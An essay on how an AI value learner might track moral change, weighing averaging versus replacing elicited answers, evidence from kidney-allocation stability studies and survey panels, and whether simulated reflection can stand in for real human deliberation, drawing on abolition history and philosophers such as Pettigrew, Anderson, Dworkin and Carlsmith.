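When the second round of answers comes in, the service can discard the model built from the first round or average it with the new one. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues for averaging in the case of a single person. He compares a person to the University of Bristol, which has lasted for generations while its members changed. Each of a person's selves is in charge for a time and decides on behalf of them all, past and future. The value used for an outcome is therefore a weighted average of what each self thinks it is worth.

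Only values go into this average. For questions of fact, Pettigrew thinks she should use her present beliefs. All her selves want to get the facts right, so none can complain if she relies on the best evidence she now has, though they could complain if she ignored what they cared about. On this view, the transplant service should replace its survival figures as soon as a better study appears, but if people start to care less about survival, it should still give some weight to how much they used to care.

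The weights depend on how closely two selves are connected. A past self gets more weight if the present self benefits from its sacrifices, shares its memories, beliefs and other mental states, or values the same things. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. Suppose a value learner has asked her to rate both every year for ten years. The first nine times she gave music 10 and physics 0, and this year she reversed the scores. With equal weights, music averages 9 and physics 1. If only the latest answer counts, music gets 0 and physics 10. Because Blandine no longer shares her earlier selves' values, Pettigrew's approach moves the result from the equal-weight average towards physics, though perhaps less so if she now benefits from sacrifices they made.

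That seems sensible for Blandine, but somebody who joined a cult last month also shares few values with her earlier selves. If the system reduced their weight, it would be giving less weight to the selves most likely to object. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the problem of the later self's approval for nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. In a paper on this problem, Pettigrew uses his averaging method to look for a better test. A value learner that kept only the latest answers would have the same problem, because it would have no record of what people valued before anyone influenced them.

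Pettigrew's rule also has a technical problem. He accepts that it can rank the same two options differently depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. His remedy is to describe everything about the outcomes that any of the person's selves will ever care about. But a value learner can't do this in advance if people are going to grow morally. Suppose that in 2035 people begin to care whether a patient looks after a disabled husband or wife. The 2025 questions didn't cover this, so the learner has no old answers on that point to average with the new ones.

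Pettigrew's formula also gives weight to future selves. The service could include them only by predicting what people will come to value, and re-elicitation was meant to make such predictions unnecessary. If the service averages all its rounds over a long enough period, the answers of people who have died will still affect its decisions. Some people would welcome this as a safeguard against fashion, but it would also slow any improvement that comes from one generation replacing another.

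I would not expect one rule to suit every case, because the right rule depends on why the answers changed.

Averaging old and new answers works well when they vary randomly, because the errors tend to cancel out. If people have really changed their minds, an average lags behind their views, so it is better to replace the old answers with the new ones. If someone has manipulated people into changing their answers, the service should keep the old ones. The answers alone aren't enough to determine which of these has happened.

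### What happens when researchers ask the same people again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They included the same six pairs in every session, changing the layout so that participants would be less likely to recognize them. In one pair, patient A would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no elderly dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Choices split almost evenly, 53% to 47%, and on average participants departed from their own usual choice about 14% of the time. The researchers put the overall rate for controversial pairs at about 10–18%, compared with 1% or less for pairs with an obvious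 answer.

Carelessness does not seem to explain this. In the larger of the two studies, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer, on average, over answers that differed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards. This is a problem for a value learner because close calls, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, are also the most informative about how a person trades one consideration against another.

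The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. People therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But some of the disagreement came from the modelling, since models fitted to answers generated from a perfectly consistent rule still agreed on only about 89% of pairs. The samples were also small, with 19 people in one analysis and 52 in the other.

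Largely the same team, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), then ran a bigger study, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. In each session participants judged 60 pairs of patients, each described by eight features, including years of life gained, child dependants, past drinking and violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

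Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs and, as in the earlier study, when the two patients were close by the participant's own standards. People who took more features into account were also less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature in each session. They then grouped the participants by how steady their answers were and, separately, by how closely the models from successive sessions matched.

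| | Models agreed more across sessions | Models agreed less across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people, who relied more and more on the feature they cared about most | 49 people, who did the same but began with more complicated models |
| **Less steady answers** | 55 people, who used many features throughout and changed little | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

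The researchers drew both dividing lines at the median, so about half the participants had to fall on the less steady side of each, however steady people were overall. The table therefore doesn't show that 153 of the 404 participants have unstable values. It is more useful for showing that answers can vary in different ways, which may call for different responses.

For example, people in the top row simplified their decisions as they went on. They may have been tired, in which case the system should prefer their earlier answers, given when they were still considering everything. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making choices, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people in the bottom row may not have formed their preferences yet, so the system should keep asking. If these people instead want to treat each case as complicated, the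 system could follow their present preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies.

The variation also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on some of each person's answers and tested it on others, its error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady people than for the 147 steadiest. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did. For the least steady group, models trained on one session also usually predicted later answers less and less accurately.

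This last result suggests that the answers were not just random. If people only made occasional slips, a model should do about as badly after two days as after eight. The models of each person also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The way people answered was probably shifting, but fatigue or practice could explain that as easily as moral thought.

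None of this is direct evidence about moral growth over years, because even the people who finished all five sessions took only a little over eight days on average. Participants were members of the public making imaginary choices, and doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. The analysis excludes more than two thirds of those recruited, and the people who kept coming back may have been unusually careful. The researchers did not record why anyone's answer changed. They asked those who finished all five sessions to describe their general strategy, but the people with steadier answers tended to list more features as important than their choices reflected. Asking for reasons would therefore help, but a value learner could not assume that the reasons were accurate.

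### Telling a changed mind from a mistaken answer

Suppose the transplant service asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question and asks them again five years later. Each person has a settled view but misreports it 10% of the time, a rate within the range found in the kidney studies. Over the five years, 5% of the people really change their minds.

Of the 950 people who haven't changed their minds, 18%, or 171, will still give different answers because they misreport in one round but not the other (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). Of the 50 who have changed their minds, 82%, or 41, will give different answers because they report correctly both times or misreport both times (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). In total, 212 people, or 21.2%, will give different answers, and only about 19% of those 212 have changed their minds.

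The service could ask each person three times per round and take the majority answer. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028).

| Out of 1,000 people | One answer per round | Majority of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ, but the view is the same | 171 | 52 |
| Answers differ, and the view has changed | 41 | 47 |
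| Share of differences that are real changes | about 19% | about 48% |

Even after six answers from each person, slightly more than half of the apparent changes are mistakes. This matters if the service is used to find out whether people have grown morally, because it would have to ask those who changed what happened to them. If it chose them using one answer per round, about four in five would have no change to explain, and some might make up an explanation because it asked for one.

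Estimating how many people have changed is much easier than identifying them. In this example, two independent answers from the same round differ 18% of the time, and answers from different rounds differ 21.2% of the time. A real change raises the chance of a difference from 18% to 82%, or by 64 points, so the extra 3.2 points mean that 5% of people have changed (3.2 ÷ 64 = 0.05). That estimate might be enough for a policy that treats everyone alike, provided the service also looked at which way the answers had moved, but not for a personal assistant that is supposed to follow one woman's values. Keswani and colleagues repeated their six pairs within each session, but their measure of response instability pools these repeats with those from different sessions.

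All these calculations assume that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. Someone in a bleak mood may misreport her view three times in the same afternoon. If all three answers always went wrong together, the majority would be no better than a single answer, and the share of real changes would stay at 19%. The service could spread the questions over several days, but people may remember what they said and repeat it to be consistent, which would make a mistake look like a firm conviction.

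Close calls are an even bigger problem, because asking again hardly helps. Suppose the average error is still 10%, but it all comes from a quarter of the people, who find the case so close that they misreport their view 40% of the time. Everyone else always answers correctly, and real changes are equally common in both groups. With one answer per round, about 28% of the differences are real changes. With three, about 29% are, because people who misreport their view 40% of the time still do so about 35% of the time when the best of three answers is used.

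She may not have a settled view at all. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose a different one each time without changing how she decides. The service should therefore let people say they are undecided, instead of forcing a choice and treating the variation as error. It would still need some way to decide such cases, because the outcome matters to the patients.

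### What AI developers do

OpenAI, which helped fund both kidney studies, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company changes the document as it learns from use and public feedback.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their rankings. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the Spec can be read in different ways and, as OpenAI acknowledges,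 the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, wrote proposals and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have done this for a much larger group. The company then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, while postponing or rejecting others.

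Anthropic, another AI developer, has also used public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how to gather people's views through Polis, an online deliberation platform, turn them into a *constitution*, a written set of principles, and train a language model to follow it.

These exercises cover the early part of the loop, in which a developer asks people, builds something from their answers and acts on it. The company decides which answers to use, so the model is not a value learner that updates itself. This gives the company a chance to catch harmful proposals, but it also means that moral growth among the public affects the model only as far as the company allows. A new version of the Model Spec or of Anthropic's constitution doesn't show that people's values have changed, because a company may revise such a document in response to a new product or a safety problem without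 asking the public anything.

Besides its 2025 exercise, OpenAI has run pilot studies that also involved around 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. But in 2025 it did not follow the same people over time or check its final proposals with the participants. OpenAI says its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time, and that better ones would give people more time to deliberate. The kidney researchers questioned the same people again, but only over a couple of weeks and without asking why their answers had changed. OpenAI collected reasons only once, so a developer could combine the two approaches by inviting some of the same participants back after a few years, repeating some of the prompts, and asking anyone whose rankings had changed what had happened in between.

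## Whether real deliberation delivers what simulated reflection promises

Suppose a developer did invite people back every few years for a century and asked them each time what had changed their minds. Could the values they held at the end stand in for the ones a computer would reach by simulating centuries of thought? The argument that they could has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Long idealized reflection improves people's values because it gives them more information, more time, greater consistency, a better imagination and discussion with others.
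2. People who go on living and arguing get the same things.
3. So, given long enough, they will make the improvements that idealized reflection would have made.

The British campaign against slavery is a useful test because almost everyone now agrees that it ended in moral progress. It began to grow quickly in the late 1780s. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons about the horrors of the slave trade soon spread across the country, while local societies petitioned Parliament and people of different classes and churches boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

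### Whether living people get the same things

| | A simulated thinker | Living people |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Everything in the model, from the start | Less at any moment, but they also find out what happens when they try something |
| **Time** | Centuries in a single memory | Centuries divided among many short lives |
| **Consistency** | Can compare all its judgements with one another | Often keep conflicting judgements apart |
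| **Imagination** | Can picture any life that the model gets right | Depend on testimony and their own experience |
| **Discussion** | With other simulated people, or with copies of itself | With people who have their own interests and can refuse |

Information and time did little to change John Newton's view of the slave trade. He had worked in it, so he knew far more about it than most of the people who later campaigned against it, and he was deeply religious. But according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had no scruples about the trade and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously.

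American slaveholders had leisure and books too. In a 2018 podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the philosopher says they filled endless volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than the North's wage workers. Thinking and talking among themselves had mostly given them better excuses. This is a problem for the first premise because it suggests that leisure, books, reflection and discussion don't improve values by themselves, whoever has them.

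A defender of simulated reflection can reply that Newton knew the facts but didn't picture them from the hold of the ship, and that idealization would have made him do so. That may be right, but then the improvement depends on a particular kind of imagination, which the designers would have to know in advance to include.

Simulated reflection has a clear advantage in consistency. The French philosopher Condorcet argued in the eighteenth century that women should have equal rights immediately, because anything less violated their rights. He believed slavery also violated rights, yet he wanted to end it so gradually that most people born into slavery in his day would have stayed slaves for decades. A program that compared the two arguments would detect the inconsistency at once, whereas people can go for generations without comparing them. But detecting it wouldn't settle which argument Condorcet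 should change, since he could have become consistent either by ending slavery immediately or by making women wait.

People deliberate while competing for money, votes and territory, and Christiano worries that this competition pushes them towards whichever beliefs spread best. A simulation could leave the competition out. Participants in the discussion of his essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* disagreed about how likely human deliberation is to go wrong, and nobody has data that would settle the question. One thought it easily more than 50% likely, for instance because people might pick up bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock them in. Another guessed about 10% for failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% for failures that are harder to avoid.

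Christiano also sees some good in competition, because a community that reasons badly tends to lose influence to communities that reason better. A simulation without competition would lack this check.

Even if people got everything in the table, they would get it in different amounts and in a different order from a simulated thinker, so they might end up with different values. They would also have the experience of living with their decisions, which pure reflection lacks.

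### What people learn by living with an answer

John Stuart Mill thought experience of this kind was essential. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that people should be free to try different ways of living, because only practice can show what each is worth. These trials are now usually called *experiments in living*, and Mill had been through one himself. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realized he would not, and fell into a long depression. Reading poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover, and he concluded that he had neglected to cultivate his feelings.

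Mill's question was as short as any of Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, and it was enough to expose a fault in his values. But he couldn't work out from it what was missing. He discovered that over the next couple of years, partly by accident.

Anderson applies the idea to whole societies. She takes moral principles to be rules that people can agree to live by together. What people can accept is partly a matter of fact, and she thinks philosophers are badly placed to know it. She uses the term "simulated deliberation" for a philosopher imagining a case and consulting her intuitions about it, not for anything run on a computer. People often regret even carefully considered real decisions once they see the results. Anderson expects deliberation about imaginary cases to be even less reliable, because nobody takes them as seriously.

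Condorcet's plan for gradual emancipation came from this kind of thinking. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam recounts that he imagined freed slaves forming mobs and taking revenge, the plantation economy collapsing, and former masters teaching their former slaves to handle freedom responsibly. Anderson partly blames his position, since he was far more privileged than the slaves in the French colonies and had no contact with them.

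Slaves supplied evidence that such thinkers lacked. Anderson points out that in the United States, slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. This was strong evidence against the slaveholders' claim that slaves were better off. Slaves also walked off plantations without passes, broke tools, and killed and roasted pigs. Anderson counts every such act as a declaration that they did not accept the rules.

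Emancipation then tested people's ideas about freedom on an enormous scale. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies experimented with systems of free labour after slavery ended. People disagreed about what the results meant. Food production fell in some places and freed people refused to work long hours, which many whites took as proof that they were unfit for freedom. But many freed people were growing food for themselves instead of sugar, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families, as one might expect free people to do. They also fought over the terms of their work. Anderson argues that this struggle made them freer than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have.

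A computer might avoid Condorcet's mistakes if it could predict what freed people would do and what they would say about it, but this would take an extraordinarily good model. HistPhil notes that when the British movement began, no one could have predicted how rapidly it would spread. Anderson's history therefore shows the limits of armchair thinking but leaves open whether a far better predictor could overcome them.

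Tam doubts that Britain learned in the way Anderson describes. Most of those who signed petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons, and the slaves in the colonies could not take part equally or directly. She also thinks many Britons arguably knew slavery was wrong long before the campaign. On her account, they tolerated it because they were loyal to a shared idea of British honour, and turned against it when campaigners convinced them that honour required abolishing it. Newton fits Anderson's account better, because he seems not to have seen that slavery was wrong.

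If Tam is right, much of the public in 1780 already believed that slavery was wrong but had to build a way to act on that belief together. A simulated philosopher who reported that slavery was wrong would have told them nothing new. A value learner could have found the belief by asking a few questions, without waiting for people to organize, but that leaves open whether it would have been entitled to act on it.

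### Whether a predicted agreement has authority

Many philosophers have tried to justify rules by showing that people *would* agree to them. John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or position in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that anyone can take up this point of view when thinking about justice. It describes the point of view as representing a general agreement among the members of a society rather than one person's judgement, but nobody has actually made that agreement.

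The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. He would probably have agreed to the suggestion if someone had raised the problem before the game, but nobody did, so he isn't breaking any agreement. The argument for abandoning the hand is that doing so is fair, and the agreement he would have made adds nothing to that argument.

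Suppose an AI tells a woman that after three hundred years of thought she would want her town to dig up its private gardens. If the AI can explain why, she can weigh the explanation today, and the three hundred years add nothing. Otherwise, she has to decide whether to trust the prediction. People often sensibly trust a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow, because doctors have track records. But no one has ever checked a prediction about three centuries of thought against the real thing, so the AI has no such record.

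Not all of Dworkin's other examples count against simulated reflection. In one, if he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he knew its value, a court still could not fairly make him sell it for that price on Wednesday, when he does know. The imagined seller knows less than the actual owner, whereas a simulated thinker would know more than the actual woman.

Dworkin also allows a doctor to give an unconscious man a transfusion if the man would have consented. This looks more like simulated reflection, but Dworkin thinks it is justified because the man was already inclined to consent and loses nothing by not being asked. That justification doesn't cover the woman with the garden, who is awake and inclined the other way.

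Rawls's answer, which Dworkin quotes, is that people should care about the imaginary agreement because they already accept the conditions built into it, or could come to accept them through philosophical argument. An advocate of simulated reflection could say the same about knowing more and thinking longer. The woman may well accept both as improvements. But she might take this as a reason to spend more time on her decisions, without accepting that three centuries of thought she never had should determine what happens to her garden.

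The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticized Rawls on different grounds. He held that nobody can justify a moral norm by working out alone what everyone would agree to, because people have to make their own case and answer one another. He therefore called for actual discussion among the people the norm would affect. Yet his test is whether all of them *could* accept the norm as participants in a discussion where only the better argument counts. Real discussions fall short of that, so his test still involves some idealization.

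Actual agreement can be terrible if nothing about it is idealized. In *Justice*, the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick imagines a group that is two-thirds white and one-third black, and asks whether the majority might agree to a society that permanently disadvantages the minority. Greed, passion and self-interest can also stop people from accepting arrangements they should accept.

The poker player's consent would have settled what he owed the other player, even if the rule had been silly. Similarly, people's actual consent can entitle a value learner to do something unwise. Dworkin's objection is therefore a good reason to ask people before acting on a prediction about them, but not a reason to expect that their own deliberation will lead them to better values.

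### Choosing among idealized selves

Anyone who wants to simulate a person's reflection has to decide how to idealize that person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines giving himself full information, which he thinks might take a brain the size of a galaxy. This enlarged self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns compute something the present Carlsmith has no concept of, a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the enlarged self warns him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether he is listening to a wiser version of himself or to an alien that started out as him.

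Idealizing a person in different ways may also produce different selves. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and a woman who cares about other people learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealization includes reading it, her idealized self will be an egoist who says that the book opened her eyes, but if it doesn't, she will still think of the book as a kind of brainwashing. Full information seems to require reading every book, including this one, but even then the order in which she reads them might affect who she becomes.

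Someone choosing among idealizations of herself could pick the one she now prefers. But she may be torn between several, and if she treats her present preference as final, she can never discover that it was a mistake. She could also pick the one her idealized self would prefer, but she has to pick an idealization first to know who that self is. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

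Requiring the idealized self to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help much either, because successful brainwashing would pass that test. Adding more checks also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of her spend a thousand years on each step, there is no clear reason not to use a hundred copies or a million years.

Many idealized versions of a person may still agree about much. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats or devote his resources to eating bricks, so he can call both mistakes without choosing among the versions. Simulated reflection could give useful warnings in such cases, but it would give no single answer where the versions disagree. His objection also assumes that moral realism is false, because if moral facts existed, they could in principle determine which version is right.

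What living people come to value also depends on which books they read and whom they happen to meet. They need procedures too, such as rules about who may vote, and they inherit most of these from old struggles and accidents. Real deliberation therefore leaves much of the choice of influences and procedures to circumstance.

Carlsmith also worries that idealization makes people passive, and real deliberation does better here. A woman who treats her idealized self as the authority on her values is always trying to match somebody else's answer. If she became that idealized self, the theory would give her no further guidance, because its standard is what she would do with full information, and she would already have it. At some point somebody has to make a choice that doesn't copy another answer. Carlsmith would still consult his hypothetical selves, but as advisers he can overrule. Even a person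 who follows a prediction of what she would choose has to choose to follow it.

### What real people leave out

People die, and some of what they learned from experience is lost. A granddaughter can read what her grandmother came to believe about war, but she has not lived through one. People also tire, which may be why some participants in the kidney studies relied more and more on a single feature as the sessions went on. A simulated thinker could have a perfect memory and never get tired.

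People also defend their own interests, often sincerely. Anderson expects those with power over others to confuse what is right with what they want, and she doubts that argument alone will correct this. She says that white Southerners who supported segregation were happy to let people talk forever, and change came only when boycotts, strikes and blocked streets disrupted ordinary life. So pressure did much to move people in her best examples. It made powerful people listen, but its strength depends on numbers and determination as well as on who is right, and it can serve a bad cause equally well.

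Some of those affected cannot apply any pressure. A pig may try to escape, but it can't organize a boycott, and people who will be born in 2300 can't do anything yet. If moral progress always required mass resistance by those who benefit from it, neither could expect any. Tam's account of Britain is more encouraging, because it describes people winning a great improvement largely for others who had little chance to take part. But slaves and former slaves could at least correct their allies, which pigs can't do. White abolitionists tended to ask for sympathy and protection, while black abolitionists insisted on full political and legal rights.

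Designers could instruct a simulated thinker to consider pigs and future people from the beginning. They would probably do so only if they already thought both mattered, so a society's blind spots could easily end up in its simulations.

Real history also happens only once. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was not inevitable. Slaves in many civilizations rebelled, and some people questioned slavery, but a lasting campaign against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, he says, several independent campaigns should have arisen. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the British campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. If the war had gone differently, slavery might have remained respectable for much longer.

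This evidence is suggestive but limited. Once the British campaign had spread around the world, other countries had less opportunity to start their own, so the lack of independent campaigns afterwards proves little. The long wait before the British campaign is better evidence for Brown's view. Even so, earlier societies may have lacked something, such as cheap printing, that would eventually have led to abolition somewhere else.

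If Brown is right, anyone who leaves moral growth to real people is relying partly on luck. A good enough simulation could run the same two centuries a hundred times with small differences. If slavery ended in 95 of the runs, people would seem to have a strong tendency to give it up. If it ended in only 12, they could easily have kept it, and they may have missed other improvements. Yudkowsky's idea of spread is meant to capture this variation. Neither result would show that ending slavery was right, but living people see only one run and don't know how typical it is.

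### Drift in long thinking and in long histories

Armstrong treats very long idealized reflection as an imperfect guide to a person's preferences, like her words and behaviour. Her values may drift during such reflection, or change at random until they happen to settle.

Settling on a moral view is weaker evidence that the view is right than it seems. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains that a person searching for reflective equilibrium uses her own morality to decide when she has finished, so an early mistake can make her stop in the wrong place. For example, a man who decided early on that all doubt was a temptation would reach equilibrium almost at once and be satisfied with it.

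The objection about drift also applies to long periods of real change. Each generation raises the next, which will mostly approve of the values it acquires. So someone who rejects three centuries of simulated thought because of drift needs a reason to trust three centuries of real history.

One advantage of real deliberation is that people can stop along the way. They can live with each step for a while and turn back if they dislike it, whereas a simulated thinker may report only the end of a long chain of thought. But people can also turn back from an improvement, as France did when it restored slavery in its colonies in 1802 after abolishing it in 1794.

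Real deliberation can go wrong because people judge each step by the values they have when they reach it. A country might become slightly less willing every decade to let its citizens criticize the government. The people of 2030 would find the laws of 2130 disgusting. But people in any decade could stop the change and wouldn't want to, because they would compare their laws with those of ten years earlier and see little difference.

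The country could record what people thought in 2030, with their reasons, and read the record aloud every ten years. That would show everyone how much their values had changed. But the people of 2130 would judge the record by their own standards, and might dismiss it as easily as people now dismiss their ancestors' objections to interracial marriage. The record would help only if they still found some of the old reasons compelling.

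Resistance is harder to ignore. If critics of the government keep leaving the country or going to prison, even people who approve of the new laws can see that something is wrong. They may still explain it away, as many whites did when they called freed people lazy. But a simulated thinker meets no resistance unless someone builds it into the model. The chance to stop therefore protects people best against changes that hurt someone who can object. It does little to prevent changes such as a gradual loss of interest in animals or future generations.

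### When the simulation contains people

A fairly crude model could predict that slaves would run away. But a computer might have to model particular people in great detail to predict what freed people in Jamaica would say about their new working conditions and whom they would persuade. Philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently detailed model of a person would be a person. If it would be, the simulation would contain people who really deliberate.

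Simulating slavery faithfully to learn what was wrong with it would make the simulated people suffer it. Designers could avoid this by keeping the simulation crude or by giving everyone in it a comfortable life, but either choice would remove some of the experience that made real deliberation informative.

Christiano's reflecting brain is a less troubling case, because the simulated brain might well be a person, and it would then be odd to call its thinking a mere prediction. Christiano takes a similar view of humanity as a whole. In the strangest version of the future he describes, an AI works out what humans would want without deferring to any biological human. He thinks this would be "more like a change than an ending", as if humanity had moved into a homelike simulation and carried on there. He doesn't expect it to happen until everyone is ready, many years after it first becomes possible.

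His remark is convincing if the simulated people really are people and everyone has moved into the simulation. Those who deliberate will then live with the results, and their thinking on computers instead of with neurons seems unimportant.

If a developer runs copies of people for several simulated centuries, the copies deliberate and change while the originals carry on outside without doing either. When the copies announce that everyone should dig up the gardens, a woman outside the simulation still has not agreed to it. Her copy started with her memories and values, so it may represent her better than most politicians do, but after several centuries it may have little in common with her.

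Deliberation is therefore real only if someone actually deliberates and the people who will live under the conclusions take part. These two conditions are usually met together. An ordinary prediction meets neither, while the copies meet only the first, because they deliberate on behalf of people who have not done so themselves.

This gets worse the faster the copies think. At a thousand times human speed, they would get through a thousand years in one year outside. The woman would then be like someone in 1026 who received the moral opinions of 2026 all at once. She could ask the copies to explain how they reached their conclusions, but she would have to think through the explanation at her own speed.

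## How slowly people's moral views change, and what waiting costs

Most people take a long time to change their moral views, and many never do. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported laws against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the organizers of the General Social Survey, a large recurring survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. Some adults may have changed their minds. Others may have kept their views until they died, while younger people who thought differently took their place, a process sociologists call *cohort replacement*.

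If adults change their minds, a value learner that asks the same people every few years can follow their moral growth. If they don't, most of the change it records will come from new people joining the population.

### How often adults change their minds

Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to separate the two in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same adults three times over four years, in panels that ran between 2006 and 2014.

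They compared two accounts of how a person answers. On the *active updating* account, she starts from her previous answer and adjusts it for whatever has influenced her since, so a change lasts until something else moves her. On the *settled dispositions* account, she has a stable tendency, and events or carelessness push her away from it only briefly. If *y*ₜ is her answer at time *t*, *v*ₜ is the new influence and *U* is her stable tendency, the accounts are

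*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ (active updating)

*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ (settled dispositions)

They predict different things about her third answer. If she is updating, the best guess is her second answer, and the first adds nothing. If she has a settled tendency, the best guess is the average of her first two answers. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

E(*y*₃) = *α* + *β*[*φy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*y*₁]

Here *β* measures how predictable the third answers are, and *φ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. A *φ* of 0.5 means any changes were temporary, and a *φ* closer to 1 means more of them lasted.

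One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 switched between the first interview and the second. If every switch had been a slip or a passing mood, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, show any sign of a lasting change. *φ* for this question was higher than for three quarters of the others.

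Kiley and Vaisey found that on most of the 183 questions they studied, less than 1% of people changed their views lastingly in two years. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 questions, including more than half of those about race, gender, family and sex. The rate never exceeded 5%, and it was highest on matters such as confidence in banks and in the executive branch of the federal government, which had themselves changed.

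A developer who had asked about abortion only twice would have counted all 257 switchers as having changed their minds. A value learner needs at least three rounds of questions before it can treat a change as real. If the transplant service asks every five years, it will not know until year ten whether a change it noticed in year five has lasted.

Gay rights were the main exception. People's answers to all six questions on the subject changed lastingly, and not only among the young. Kiley and Vaisey connect this with the heavy public attention the issue received in those years, when President Obama and other leading politicians endorsed gay marriage. American opinion on legalizing marijuana also changed a good deal, but mostly because younger generations replaced older ones. So adults can revise a moral view fairly quickly when it is widely debated. But people can only debate a few issues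 at once, and most moral questions never get that much attention.

Age made less difference than one might expect. On some questions, including whether doctors should let terminal patients die, evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. On eight others, older people changed more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until their own parents are old.

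These findings probably understate how much people change. Four years is a short time, and errors in people's answers make lasting change harder to detect. The method also cannot detect a shift that moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, because *α* absorbs it. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that much longer panels have produced growing evidence of change after major life transitions. Even so, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* says researchers have converged on the view that adults sometimes shift substantially but rarely change most of their attitudes permanently.

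### Ten points in seventeen years

Cohort replacement changes a population's moral views slowly. Suppose newcomers replace 1.5% of adults each year, and 70% of the newcomers support some moral view, compared with 30% of the people they replace. Support then rises by 0.015 × (70 − 30) = 0.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, a ten-point rise takes about 17 years.

Adults who change their minds can speed this up a little. If 1% of them make a lasting change every two years, and three quarters of those move towards the view, the net gain is another 0.25 points a year. A ten-point shift would then take about 12 years.

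In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI developers to pace their progress and asked for an extra year or two. That much time might be very useful for making AI systems safer, but in the example it would raise support for the new moral view by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. People who want AI development to wait for moral growth are therefore asking for a far longer delay than those who want time for more safety work.

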